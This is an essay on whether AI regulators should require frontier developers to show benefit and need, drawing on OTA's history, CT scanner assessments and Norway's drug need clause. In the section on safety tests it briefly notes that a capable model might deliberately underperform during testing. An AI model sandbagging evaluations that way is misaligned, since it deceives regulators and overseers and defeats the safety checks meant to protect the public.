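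Häggström thinks most people would reject such bargains, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. The decision-maker may also be unusually willing to gamble. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, but that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Arbel and colleagues would often forgo enormous benefits to prevent extinction, partly because human life is already extremely valuable and people would continue to innovate without highly capable AI. Bostrom replies that forgoing superintelligence isn't safe either, since everyone alive will eventually die without it.

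### Would passing the safety test first solve the problem?

The Future of Life Institute would require developers to show both safety and a favourable balance of benefits. If the law treats these as separate conditions, a developer that fails the safety test cannot make up for it with promised benefits. Suppose the regulator's limit is a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. The company that promised to end all deaths a year sooner, with a 0.5 percent risk of extinction, would be refused even though it passed the benefit test.

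Benefits could still influence where the limit is set. Häggström recounts that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would tolerate up to a 2 percent risk of extinction from AI, partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. If legislators shared that hope and set the limit at 2 percent, the safety test would allow the gamble it was meant to prevent.

The regulator also has to find out whether a model is within the limit. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and that a capable model might deliberately underperform during testing. If the results are ambiguous, officials who know that patients are waiting for a cure may interpret them generously. Lawmakers could reduce this pressure by having a separate body rule on safety before the developer submits its benefit case, though the members of that body would presumably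 already know about the cure.

A fixed limit also has a drawback, because it would forbid Bostrom's surgery even when surgery was the patient's best chance. An emergency exception, such as the one Arbel and colleagues suggest, would help in a pandemic but would also give companies a reason to describe ordinary diseases as emergencies.

A need test adds some protection beyond the safety test, because a developer can cite a promised cure only if safer tools could not deliver it. The futurist David Wood argues that restricted AI systems could provide the economic and humanitarian benefits that leaders hope for. If a specialised protein-design program could find a drug without being able to hack a hospital, the developer of a general-purpose model could not use that drug to justify the hacking risk. If no specialised program could find it, the developer would have a much stronger case, but the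 model would still have to pass the safety test.

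## How did technology assessment offices judge new technologies?

A regulator who asked for a benefit case would need a way to check it, and technology assessment is one source of methods. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform public decisions. The US Congress founded the first office for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972, and several European parliaments later created their own. These offices gathered evidence about benefits and harms, compared technologies with their alternatives, and described legislators' options. They gave advice but could not block a technology.

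### Why Congress created OTA

In the early 1960s Congress was funding ever larger science programmes but had few experts of its own. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often took advice from the very scientists who would spend the money. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that the most important reason for founding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was the wish for advice independent of the president. Concern about environmental damage was another reason. Emilio Daddario, the congressman who led the campaign, thought technology contributed to almost every major social ill and to almost every solution, and wanted Congress to learn when to apply it and when not to.

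Critics called technology assessment "technology arrestment". The economist Larry Ruff told Daddario's subcommittee that societies were too complex for any committee to work out a technology's effects, even in hindsight, and that charging polluters a fee would work better. Daddario replied that he had no intention of regulating every new gadget. When the bill reached the House floor in 1972, its new sponsor, John Davis, promised that the office would have no policymaking powers over Congress.

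The resulting Technology Assessment Act, reprinted in OTA's *The OTA Legacy*, required the office to provide early indications of the "probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. OTA also had to identify other technologies and programmes that could achieve the same goals, and compare their effects. Congress thus asked for the information that a benefit test requires and the comparison with alternatives that a need test adds. The Act did not specify how much benefit would be enough, because Congress would decide that itself, using OTA's findings as one factor.

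Six senators and six representatives governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), with equal numbers from each party and a chair that alternated between the two chambers. This board appointed the director, chose which major studies to undertake and authorised their release. It could compel witnesses to testify, but never used that power. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, explained in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that board members who chaired other committees could help when an agency was reluctant to hand over information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), OTA produced about 750 reports and papers before Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

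### One assessment, from request to publication

In the mid-1970s American hospitals were rushing to buy CT scanners, which combine X-ray equipment with a computer to image cross sections of the body. The Mayo Clinic installed the country's first commercial unit in June 1973. By May 1977 at least 401 were in use, at about half a million dollars each, and Congress was worried about rising medical bills.

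Two Senate committees asked OTA to investigate. The Finance Committee wanted to know how useful the scanners were, what they cost and how planning for such devices could improve. The Human Resources Committee came close to asking for a needs-based justification requirement. It asked whether "a reasonable amount of justification" should come before costly new medical technologies entered general use, and pointed out that makers of new drugs already had to prove efficacy and safety, while the law required no such proof for other new technologies.

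OTA's *The Assessment Process* describes how the office usually handled a request. Staff checked whether they had the resources, whether they could provide useful information, and whether members of both parties were interested. The director then sent a proposal to the board. If the board approved it, the staff typically spent one to two years on the study, helped by contractors and an advisory panel of experts and stakeholders. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA looked for a wide range of opinions and did not ask panel members to agree, since the office alone was responsible for the conclusions.

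Staff at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) searched the medical literature up to May 1977 and telephoned every state's health planning agency for *Policy Implications of the Computed Tomography (CT) Scanner* (1978). No public body had a complete list of scanners, so they built one from import records, manufacturers' lists and journal articles, and called hospitals to settle doubtful cases. The advisers on OTA's health programme included a hospital director, a statistician, several economists and a trade union official. Staff circulated about 200 copies of an early memorandum, then sent a first draft to the advisers and about 100 outside people and groups. They did considerable new research in response and sent out a second draft.

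The report gave Congress seven policy options and recommended none of them. For example, Congress could set up a formal process for evaluating medical technologies, or have Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, base its payments on the results of those evaluations. It could also let a federal agency restrict each device to approved uses, or extend the review of hospital purchases to private doctors. According to Blair, OTA made recommendations only in its first assessment and afterwards thought that had probably been a mistake. Leaving the choice to Congress helped OTA because it answered to both parties.

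*Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review, reports that congressional staff praised the office's objectivity but complained that full reports arrived slowly and could be hard to read. A developer might release several successors to a frontier model before an assessment this thorough was finished.

### Did the scanner do any good?

OTA judged the value of diagnostic machines on five levels, using a scheme by the physician Harvey Fineberg and his colleagues. There was less evidence for the levels closer to what patients care about.

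| Level | Question | Evidence by 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | Does the machine work reliably? | Yes, after engineers had fixed most early faults |
| Diagnostic accuracy | Do doctors using it reach the right diagnosis? | For 80 to 100 percent of patients in most studies of head scans |
| Diagnostic impact | Does it replace other tests? | Partly, though the total number of tests rose |
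| Therapeutic impact | Does it change treatment? | Little information |
| Patient outcome | Are patients healthier? | Little information |

Even the accuracy figures were less reliable than they look, because many researchers had checked the scans against other tests that could also be wrong. In one comparison with autopsies, the scan was at least partly right for 88 percent of patients but completely right for only 55 percent. OTA added that probably no other existing technique would have found the missed abnormalities either. A regulator would therefore have judged the scanner more favorably by comparing it with the older tests than by expecting it to be perfect.

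Those tests were also unpleasant. To see blood vessels in the head, doctors injected a dye and took ordinary X-rays, which required two to four days in hospital. Several hospitals performed 15 to 34 percent fewer of these examinations after they acquired a scanner. A patient who avoided one benefited even if the treatment and outcome were the same, so a benefit test that counted only cures would have left out part of the scanner's value.

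Some of the missing evidence on treatment appeared in 1978, when Wittenberg, Fineberg and colleagues published *Clinical efficacy of computed body tomography*. They surveyed the doctors of 184 patients and found that a body scan had contributed to a change in therapy for 17 percent of the patients. This was evidence for the fourth level, but it came from the doctors' own accounts and did not show whether the patients recovered better. *Computed tomography* (1978) called long-term outcome the most important criterion but noted that measuring it required carefully controlled studies over many years.

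AI developers face a similar problem. They can report how many programming tasks a model completes, much as radiologists could report the accuracy of a scan. Showing that this improves people's lives takes longer, and any improvement depends on what users do with the answers.

### How many scanners did a state need?

Certificate-of-need laws require approval for large medical investments, so many state planners had to decide whether hospitals could buy scanners. Some estimated need by setting a ratio of scanners to people. Indiana allowed one scanner in each service area with more than 100,000 people, while Alabama suggested an area should have at least 500,000. Others counted patients with relevant diseases, as Kentucky did when it estimated that 46,000 of its people needed scans each year.

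A third group counted the older tests that scans could replace. Planners in south central Pennsylvania used the formula

scans needed = (0.90A + 0.20B + 0.75C) × K,

where A is the yearly number of brain scans using radioactive tracers, B the number of dye-based blood vessel examinations, and C the number of X-rays of the brain's fluid spaces. K adjusts for referrals and other local circumstances. Suppose an area performs 2,000, 500 and 100 of these tests respectively, and K is 1. It needs 1,975 CT scans, fewer than the 2,500 a year that national guidelines expected from one machine. If doctors also want to scan 5,000 people with headaches, the area needs nearly three machines. The formula assumes that the old tests were necessary and leaves out anyone whom doctors would never have put through them.

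Massachusetts officials tried formulas from 11 sources and found that their state needed anywhere from 5 to 52 CT scanners. An official could therefore have justified either approving or refusing many of the same applications by choosing a different formula. OTA concluded that planners could not adequately estimate need until doctors had established which patients should be scanned. GAO's *Computed Tomography Scanners*, a January 1978 report by Congress's audit office, found that the federal government had 16 scanners and planned to buy 29 more, also with only limited information to justify the need for them.

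Heavy use could not settle the question because doctors and hospitals had financial reasons to scan. OTA estimated that a scanner made a yearly profit of $51,000 to $291,000, and insurance covered much of the cost for patients. The average cost of an examination also fell as hospitals used a scanner more. Rhode Island estimates cited in OTA's chapter *Reimbursement* put it at $247 for a scanner performing 1,000 examinations a year and $86 for one performing 3,000. Fewer, busier scanners would therefore have saved money, though patients in thinly populated areas might have had to travel further.

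### What happened after the report

Congressional staff, especially at the Finance Committee, wanted an update to the report. In its *Summary and Conclusions*, OTA found that the problems it had identified in 1978 "remain largely unaddressed", and it reprinted the old policy options. Hospitals and clinics installed about 40 scanners a month in 1977 but only about 17 a month by early 1980. OTA found no good evidence that planning rules had caused the slowdown. By then more than 80 percent of the largest hospitals had a scanner, so installations may have slowed because the market was becoming saturated.

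The Office of Technology Assessment's 1981 update, *Policy Implications of the Computed Tomography (CT) Scanner*, called the machine revolutionary and saw little doubt that it had been remarkably useful. The radiologists who had embraced it without waiting for controlled trials were right about its value, even if hospitals sometimes overused it. Their success is an argument against requiring proof of better health before the first sale, but enthusiasm is not a reliable guide in general. The update also describes a pattern in which doctors desperate to help their patients adopt a treatment quickly, then gradually abandon it if the test results are bad.

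Britain came closer to requiring evidence before adoption because its health service had a fixed budget. The government bought a few head scanners, evaluated them, and then adopted a policy of placing one in each health region. Body scanners were harder to control because hospitals could get them even when the health service refused to pay. By April 1977 the country had 11 installed or on order, but the health service had officially acquired only three. Philanthropists, charities and endowment funds had supplied the other eight.

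### Which methods could support a benefit case?

Forecasters estimate how a technology will spread and what it will do. Their estimates can soon prove wrong, even for a single well-understood machine. In January 1978, GAO thought that as many as 2,500 CT scanners might be operating in the United States by 1980, but in May 1980 there were 1,471. Scenarios describe several plausible futures instead of predicting one. For a coding model, one scenario might have programmers use the time they save to fix security flaws, and another might have criminals find those flaws first. Scenarios can show a regulator which assumptions a benefit case depends on, but not how likely each future is.

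Assessors can also test whether a specific fear is justified. In the 1980s OTA studied whether the electric power system would collapse if Congress allowed more competition. It concluded that the change was technically manageable if done carefully, and Blair says events bore this out. Asking a narrow question helped, and a developer could similarly ask whether hospitals would still function if a model they relied on failed for a day.

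Cost-effectiveness analysis measures the cost of obtaining one unit of a chosen result. *Utilization and cost-effectiveness of cranial computed tomography at a university hospital* (1978) applied it to 3,070 head scans at George Washington University Hospital. Just over a third produced a clinically important diagnosis, at an average cost of $800 per diagnosis. The cost per diagnosis was $411 for patients in a coma but $3,500 for patients whose only symptom was a headache. Scanning was therefore much better value for coma patients than for headache patients, a difference that the overall average does not show.

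This method is probably the most useful for a need test, because an analyst can compare the cost of the same result with and without the new product. Its weakness is that the answer depends on which result the analyst chooses. The hospital's calculation left out the value of a clear scan that reassured a frightened patient, and it counted an untreatable tumour the same as a treatable one. For a general-purpose model, the analyst would need a different unit for each use, and somebody would have to decide how many hours of programmers' time one prevented infection is worth.

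Expert panels can check such calculations and notice what they omit. Panels are faster than trials and can consider evidence that does not fit a formula, but their approval is a poor substitute for data on users. Many experts also earn their living from the technology they are judging, as radiologists did from scanners. OTA partly guarded against this by seeking disagreement, because a regulator learns more from knowing that two economists reject an estimate than from a compromise sentence that hides their objection.

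The Danish consensus conference adds people with no professional stake. The Danish Board of Technology, a body set up to advise parliament and encourage public debate, held the first in 1987, on gene technology. Organisers typically choose about 15 citizens of varied backgrounds, who spend two weekends learning about the subject and drafting questions. The citizens question experts at a public meeting lasting several days and then write a report with their recommendations.

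Such a panel can judge whether the hours a model saves are worth a higher risk of cyberattacks, but it cannot measure those hours. Fifteen people cannot represent a country, and the organisers influence the outcome by choosing the experts and the reading. Seeking consensus can also pressure a doubtful minority to agree. A regulator could reduce these problems by holding several panels with different experts and publishing the dissents.

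In constructive technology assessment, which Dutch researchers developed in the 1980s, designers meet users and other affected people while the design is still open, and change it in response. The method addresses the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can easily change a new technology but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time they know the effects, changing it has become expensive. If nurses tried an AI note-taking tool before its release, for example, they might ask for a link from each sentence to the recording, so that they could catch invented symptoms.

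The nurses' experience would be good evidence for a benefit case because it would show what problem the tool solves and whether a simpler tool would do. However, the developer usually decides whom to invite and which requests to accept, and participants who have spent months improving a product may become reluctant to say that nobody needs it. A separate group should therefore judge the finished version. The method is also easier to apply to a note-taking tool than to the model underneath it, because the developer could not identify most of the model's future users.

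### Europe's parliamentary offices and AI

France's parliament created an assessment office in 1983, followed by the European Parliament in 1987, Britain's parliament in 1989 and Germany's in 1990. The French office consists of deputies and senators who conduct the studies themselves and make recommendations. The British office publishes short briefings that outside experts review, and leaves the conclusions to members of parliament. The German parliament relies on researchers at an institute in Karlsruhe.

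Generative AI is as broad a subject as any these offices have handled. The French office completed a report on ChatGPT and its successors in November 2024, with 18 proposals, some intended for the international AI summit in Paris the following February. In January 2025 the British office published two briefings on a narrower subject, AI in mental health care. One covered opportunities and delivery, and the other covered ethics and regulation.

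With the narrower subject, a regulator could ask whether patients who use a chatbot recover better than those who wait for a therapist or use a printed self-help course. Even an unfavourable report from a parliamentary office would not keep the chatbot off the market, because the office's reports bind neither companies nor regulators. Parliament would first have to pass a law giving somebody the power to refuse approval.

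## Why was the Office of Technology Assessment abolished, and what followed?

Congress ended OTA's funding in 1995 mainly because the office was small, little known and easy to cut. Opponents called it slow, duplicative and biased, but those complaints long predated the decision to close it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, later took over part of its work, and no attempt to revive OTA had succeeded by early December 2026. A body with the power to refuse frontier models would be harder to overlook than OTA was, but its opponents would also have more money.

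### How OTA lost its funding

In March 1995, OTA had a budget of $21.97 million and 190 employees, and produced about 50 publications a year, according to *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The budget was less than 1 percent of the $2.4 billion that Congress spent on itself and its agencies. Republicans had just won control of both chambers, and AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995) reported that Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from that total. Closing OTA would provide about a ninth of the saving.

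As a compromise, Amo Houghton, the Republican who chaired OTA's board, proposed cutting OTA's budget to $15 million and moving the agency into the Congressional Research Service, which answers legislators' research questions.

| Date in 1995 | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June | House votes on replacing another rescue plan with Houghton's | 228–201 in favour |
| 21 June | House votes on adding Houghton's plan to the spending bill | 213–214, defeated |
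| 22 June | House repeats the second vote | 220–204 in favour |
| 20 July | Senate votes on setting aside a similar $15 million plan | 54–45 in favour |
| 27 July | Negotiators from both chambers agree on a final bill | No funding for OTA |

The House voted again because Democrats complained that Republican leaders had ignored two members who were trying to vote, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). Before the repeat vote, subcommittee chairman Ron Packard warned that the Speaker strongly opposed the plan and that it would take $16.5 million from the Library of Congress. The Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows that the plan passed anyway.

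Ernest Hollings, a Democrat, proposed the Senate plan, and its sponsors included the Republicans Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens. After it failed, the negotiators accepted the view of Harry Reid, another Democrat, that OTA was "a luxury", according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* quotes OTA's director, Roger Herdman, as doubting that Congress could get elsewhere what OTA had provided.

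The office closed at the end of September, but Congress never repealed the law that created it. An agency that depends on yearly funding can close even if one chamber votes to keep it, because both chambers must agree to renew the money.

### Was OTA slow or duplicative?

Even OTA's supporters accepted that it could be slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that its reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. Peter Blair, a former OTA official, agrees that timing was a problem. But he later worked for the National Academies, a group of scientific institutions that advise the government, and told Statecraft that the Academies may have struggled with timing even more. The House committee that wanted to close OTA named the Academies as a possible substitute, so speed was probably not the committee's main concern.

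OTA could also respond quickly once it had finished a large study. When Congress was debating clean air legislation in the late 1980s, OTA followed its report on the subject by modelling how particular provisions would affect individual states. An AI regulator could similarly study a field such as medicine in advance and update its findings when a developer submitted a model.

Packard argued mainly that OTA duplicated the work of other bodies. He conceded that it had done a good job but said that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work. Kunkle found that members of Congress had raised concerns about duplication when they first considered creating the office. If other bodies were already doing the same work, they should have been able to replace OTA easily after 1995.

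The agencies Packard named may have had the skills to do OTA's work, but for a long time they did not replace it. The Congressional Research Service cites an analysis that found Congress briefly asked the National Academies for more studies, then returned to its earlier level of requests. GAO published its first technology assessment in 2002 and had published only 16 by April 2020, fewer than one a year. OTA had averaged more than 30 reports and papers a year, though many were short. A supporter of the closure could still argue that Congress must not have needed the missing studies very much, since it managed without them.

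### The dispute over missile defence

The charge of bias concerned missile defence more than any other subject. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against ballistic missiles. The following year OTA published a background paper on whether such a shield would work, written by Ashton Carter, who later became secretary of defence. Blair says the evidence was fairly clear that the shield would not work as first envisioned.

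The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. OTA's director, John Gibbons, had three analysts review it, and they praised it and advised against withdrawal. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that the reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence. It also noted that experts from the missile defence programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had questioned the paper's accuracy, and accused OTA of disclosing highly sensitive information. OTA kept the paper in circulation and published two more critical assessments, in 1985 and 1988. Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, called this work "pernicious and distorted".

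The timing makes it unlikely that Congress closed OTA simply as a punishment. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress raised the limit on OTA's permanent staff from 130 in fiscal year 1983 to 143 in 1985, and left it there for a decade. OTA's budget, adjusted for inflation, peaked in 1992, eight years after Carter's paper. Blair, who worked at OTA during the dispute, doubts that the dispute was the most important cause. But Republicans did not control both chambers until 1995, so some of OTA's critics may have been waiting for a chance to close it.

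OTA's reputation for bias may have done more harm after the closure. A 2004 article in the journal The New Atlantis called it the most significant reason Republicans opposed bringing OTA back.

Carter's question was narrow and largely technical, but a president's major policy depended on the answer. An official who ruled that society did not need a new AI model would be even easier to accuse of bias, because the ruling would depend partly on which needs the official thought mattered.

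### Too few friends

Congress rarely closes agencies, because the people who benefit from them resist. In *The Death of an Agency*, Bimber (1998) argues that Congress chose to close OTA because it had a tiny budget, low visibility and no constituency to defend it. Republicans could present themselves as fiscally responsible without challenging any powerful interest. The Harvard Ash Center (2024) likewise calls the cut "largely symbolic".

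GAO's treatment supports this explanation. Connie Mack, the Republican senator in charge of the bill, told colleagues that GAO's staff would fall from 5,150 to 3,865, according to the Congressional Record (1995). That cut was nearly seven times the size of OTA's entire staff, yet GAO survived. Cutting a quarter of GAO's staff saved far more money than closing OTA, but only the closure let Republicans say they had eliminated an entire agency.

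OTA's supporters were mostly committee chairs, who requested its studies and sat on its board. About a third of the members of Congress were new in 1995, and Blair recalls that newcomers did not know what OTA was. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) concludes that the office closed because too few members ever used it. In the late 1970s, after critics accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking control of OTA, the board stepped back from hiring staff and choosing advisers. This made the office more trusted but gave politicians less of a personal stake in it.

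OTA was also vulnerable because it depended on committees for work. Mack complained that it had never studied the Superconducting Super Collider, an enormous particle accelerator that Congress had funded and then cancelled. Hollings replied that the committee chairs already supported the project and did not want a study. OTA therefore took the blame for the committees' choice not to request one. A law could protect an AI assessor from this by requiring an assessment of every frontier model, whether or not any politician wanted it.

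### Two closures in Europe

The Danish Board of Technology was better known abroad than most assessment bodies because it had pioneered the consensus conference. It lost its state grant and public status after the Danish budget negotiations of 2011, and since 2012 it has been a private non-profit foundation that has to find its own projects and funding. Involving citizens had won the Board admirers, but its citizens' panels disbanded after a few weeks, so they could not act as a constituency to defend its budget.

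The Flemish parliament in Belgium opened its technology assessment institute in 2000 and abolished it from 1 January 2013. The Flemish Institute for Technological Research, a public research organisation, took over its work and several of its staff.

In both countries the work could continue elsewhere because anyone may give advice. If an AI regulator lost its legal authority, a foundation could continue publishing opinions about whether society needs a new model, but it could not refuse permission to release one, which is the regulator's most important function.

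### What took over in Washington

Congress rebuilt part of OTA's function inside GAO. In 2001 it set aside up to $500,000 for a trial, in which GAO studied fingerprint scanners and other biometric technologies for border control. In 2019 GAO created a separate team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The team began with 49 people, and GAO planned to expand it to as many as 140, close to OTA's limit on permanent staff. Blair thinks GAO has struggled to reproduce OTA's strengths, such as peer review and access to outside experts.

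The team has published a series of reports on generative AI. A June 2024 report explained the technology and its commercial uses, and another that October examined how companies train and test their models. In April 2025 GAO reported on environmental and human effects. It found that training and running these systems can take large amounts of electricity and water, but that companies generally do not report the details. One of its policy options was for government to encourage better data collection and reporting. A regulator that could refuse a release would be better able to get these figures, because it could reject any benefit case that left them out.

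GAO's size has not protected it from political attack. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have cut its budget roughly in half, to about $415 million. GAO was then investigating whether the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld money approved by Congress. The final law, passed in November 2025, kept the budget at about $812 million. Legislators value many things GAO does besides technology assessment, which probably helped it keep its funding. An office that only judged the need for AI models would not have that protection.

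### Attempts to bring OTA back

Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, tried in 2004 to restore some of OTA's capabilities and lost by 115 votes to 252, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reported that later attempts failed by 191 to 236 in 2017 and by 195 to 217 in 2018. Support among those voting rose from 31 percent in 2004 to 47 percent in 2018.

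In 2019 the House approved $6 million for OTA, less than a fifth of the office's last budget after adjusting for inflation, but the final spending law left the money out. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) largely attributes this to a review that Congress had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration. The reviewers recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and appointing a science adviser. They did not evaluate reopening OTA, partly because Congress had declined to reopen it for more than two decades. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again, as Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported.

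*Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write GAO's existing technology assessment team into law. The draft was published on a Senate website and was still seeking sponsors. A companion draft, *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create the office of a congressional science and technology adviser.

On 29 October 2026 Mark Takano, a Democrat, and four colleagues introduced a bill to replace OTA with a Congressional Office of Technology, according to the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). One of the four is Jay Obernolte, the Republican who also introduced the FRONTIER Act. The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, which might attract more users than OTA had. But the bill specifies no funding, and Will (2026) pointed out in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office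 is underway* that Congress had only about two months left to pass it.

### Would the power to refuse releases protect a regulator?

More people were indifferent to OTA than were committed to opposing it. An agency that could refuse to let frontier models be deployed would face both indifference and committed opposition. OTA spent less than $500 million in its whole existence, and a single refusal could cost a developer more than that in lost sales. The developer would know exactly what it had lost, but people whom the refusal had saved from a cyberattack would never find out. Rival developers might welcome a particular refusal, but they would know that their own models could be refused next.

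Legal powers might nevertheless make the agency harder to remove. Suppose the law bans the release of any frontier model without approval. If Congress stopped paying the reviewers, developers could not release new models and would have to ask Congress to restore the staff or repeal the ban. Repeal would need the approval of both chambers and normally the president, whereas OTA disappeared because the two chambers failed to agree on renewing its funding.

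This protection would fail if developers could deploy whenever the regulator missed a deadline, because opponents could then defeat the requirement by cutting the regulator's staff. The ban would remain in the law without effect, much as OTA's founding act does.

Charging developers for reviews would reduce the agency's dependence on annual budgets. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets almost half its money from company fees, but these protect some of its work more than the rest. When the government announced 3,500 job cuts at the FDA in March 2025, it said it would spare the people who review drugs and medical devices. Companies pay for reviews because they want decisions, so an AI agency funded in the same way might keep the staff who process applications and lose those who study whether the approved models had helped anyone. Fees could also make the agency reluctant to offend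 the companies that pay them.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has strong legal powers and is funded by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, without an annual vote in Congress. In April 2025 its leaders tried to dismiss most of its staff, but a federal judge temporarily blocked them. That July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. Opponents of the dismissals could go to court to enforce the bureau's legal duties, but its independent funding still depended on Congress.

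Congress can also abolish an agency that has the power to refuse permission. A few months after ending OTA's funding, it closed the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had regulated railways since 1887 and at one time decided whether the public needed new railway lines and trucking services. Congress had already removed most of the commission's powers because legislators had come to believe competition would serve customers better. Closing it still required a separate law, and a new board took over its remaining duties.

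An AI regulator would find it easier to keep the support that OTA lacked if it had clear clients. Hospitals, for example, might rely on its findings when choosing a model, and insurers might offer lower premiums to businesses that used approved models. These clients would have their own reasons to defend the regulator, and unlike OTA's committee chairs, they would not all lose their positions in one election. However, most of them would want to know whether a model was safe and worked well, and fewer would have a reason to defend the part of the agency that refused a safe and useful model because existing ones were good enough.

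## How did Norway's medical need clause for drugs work?

For about fifty years, Norway's medical need clause let a company sell a new drug only if patients needed it. Health officials used the clause to refuse safe and useful drugs because existing ones were good enough. It is the closest precedent for a need test on frontier models, though few people would defend an AI regulator for refusing models on those grounds. The clause helped to keep the number of drugs low and probably stopped doctors from overusing some antibiotics. Its effects on drug prices and quality are much less certain, and Norway had several advantages that an AI regulator would lack.

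### From "justified" to "needed"

Norway's drug law of 1928 made companies get approval before they sold any factory-made medicine. The medicine had to be "medically justified", and officials also checked its ingredients, price and advertising. Ten years later, after a medicine containing sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people, American lawmakers introduced an approval system that focused on safety. *Less Is More* (Hobæk and Lie, 2019), a history based on the health authorities' archives, shows that Norwegian lawmakers were worried about quackery and a "flood of bogus drugs", and did not mention safety among the criteria. Officials gradually came to interpret "medically justified" as including safety.

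In 1938 parliament added a requirement that a medicine also be needed, which took effect in 1941. The change caused no controversy in parliament or the newspapers, though it looks radical now, because officials already interpreted the old wording in much the same way.

Karl Evang, the director of health from 1938 to 1972, decided what the new word meant in practice. He wanted Norwegians to have every valuable drug and otherwise as few products as possible. With a short list, doctors could know their drugs well and pharmacies could hold less stock. Officials hoped the complete drug manual would fit in a white coat pocket.

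No law or regulation defined need, and the health director kept a definition out of the guidelines to leave officials room for judgement. Officials had rules of thumb for how many brands of the same drug the country needed, but the figures varied: two or three in a 1953 memo, three or four in Evang's textbook, and five to seven in a later account for foreign readers. They allowed 11 brands of penicillin. A cheaper copy of an existing drug normally counted as needed too.

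### From application to reassessment

Brooks and Geyer (2016), in *Whatever happened to the Norwegian Medical Need Clause?*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. A committee of the drug control agency asked whether there was a medical need for the product. If there was none, it stopped there.
2. Once the agency had approved a drug, officials negotiated its price, which could not be out of proportion to its value.
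3. The approval lasted five years.
4. The agency then reassessed the drug's quality, safety, efficacy and need. A drug that fell short came off the list or received a conditional approval.
5. Doctors who wanted a drug that the agency had not approved could apply for a special licence.

The agency judged need first, so it avoided fully evaluating drugs it was going to refuse anyway and had more time for the important ones. Companies did not formally have to run clinical trials, but they needed some kind of trial data to compare their product with those on sale. The steps were not entirely separate. In one case, officials rejected an antibiotic as not needed but offered to reconsider if the company lowered the price.

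An expert whom Brooks and Geyer interviewed called the five-year limit the most important part of the clause. A drug that patients needed in 1970 might be unnecessary by 1975 because something better had arrived. Without the limit, officials could have kept new products out but would have had much more trouble removing old ones.

Between 1981 and 1983 the agency rejected about 40 percent of applications. It cited lack of need as at least part of the reason in 60 percent of those rejections, or roughly one in four applications. Norway had about 2,200 products on sale, while European countries outside the Nordic region had between 7,000 and 25,000. The clause cannot explain this whole gap, because the other Nordic countries also had few products on sale.

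Special licences made the system much less strict than these figures suggest. Officials issued 16,000 of them in 1977 and turned down very few requests. The drugs involved accounted for 2.4 percent of the country's spending on medicines that year, but for as much as 20 percent in some large regional hospitals. Doctors could therefore usually still prescribe a drug that had been refused approval, but had to fill in a form for each patient. This probably helps explain why they rarely protested. In a 1974 survey, only a small fraction of doctors wanted the authorities to be less involved.

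### Decisions behind closed doors

Evang appointed a council of doctors and pharmacists, led its monthly meetings and made the final decision on every drug. After 1964 the director shared this power with a five-member board, which he also headed. The outside consultants were anonymous. Companies could complain and ask the board to reconsider, but they could not appeal on the medical merits. When critics objected to this in 1964, Evang replied that the board already had the best medical knowledge in the country, so it would often be impossible to find anyone qualified to overrule it.

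Secrecy gave officials some protection from lobbying. In 1965 they also banned personal meetings between companies and board members. Brooks and Geyer contrast this with the later, more open system, in which the agency rejected the melanoma drug ipilimumab and then permitted it after patient groups campaigned. The example does not prove that the old system made better decisions, since the patients may have been right.

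Outsiders also had no way of knowing why a drug had failed. Staff of the medicines agency told Brooks and Geyer that the government had at some point asked officials to reduce spending, and that the officials had added an unwritten economic element to the clause. A company could therefore prepare medical evidence and lose on economic grounds without ever learning why. An AI developer preparing a benefit case would have the same difficulty if the law did not define need.

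### Penicillin lozenges and cephalosporins

In 1946 Evang's council received applications to sell penicillin in new forms, such as lozenges. The officials knew of no clear clinical proof that overuse would produce resistant bacteria, but overuse of an older group of drugs had already done so, and some patients were becoming allergic to penicillin. The council refused several products. A Danish doctor whom Evang consulted agreed that the reports on resistance were inconclusive but advised against "a population uncritically munching penicillin". The council eventually approved the lozenges, reluctantly, but made each prescription valid only once.

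This reasoning is close to the argument for a need test on AI, because each unnecessary lozenge slightly raises the risk for people who didn't buy one. Officials were willing to act before they had proof of harm because injections already worked.

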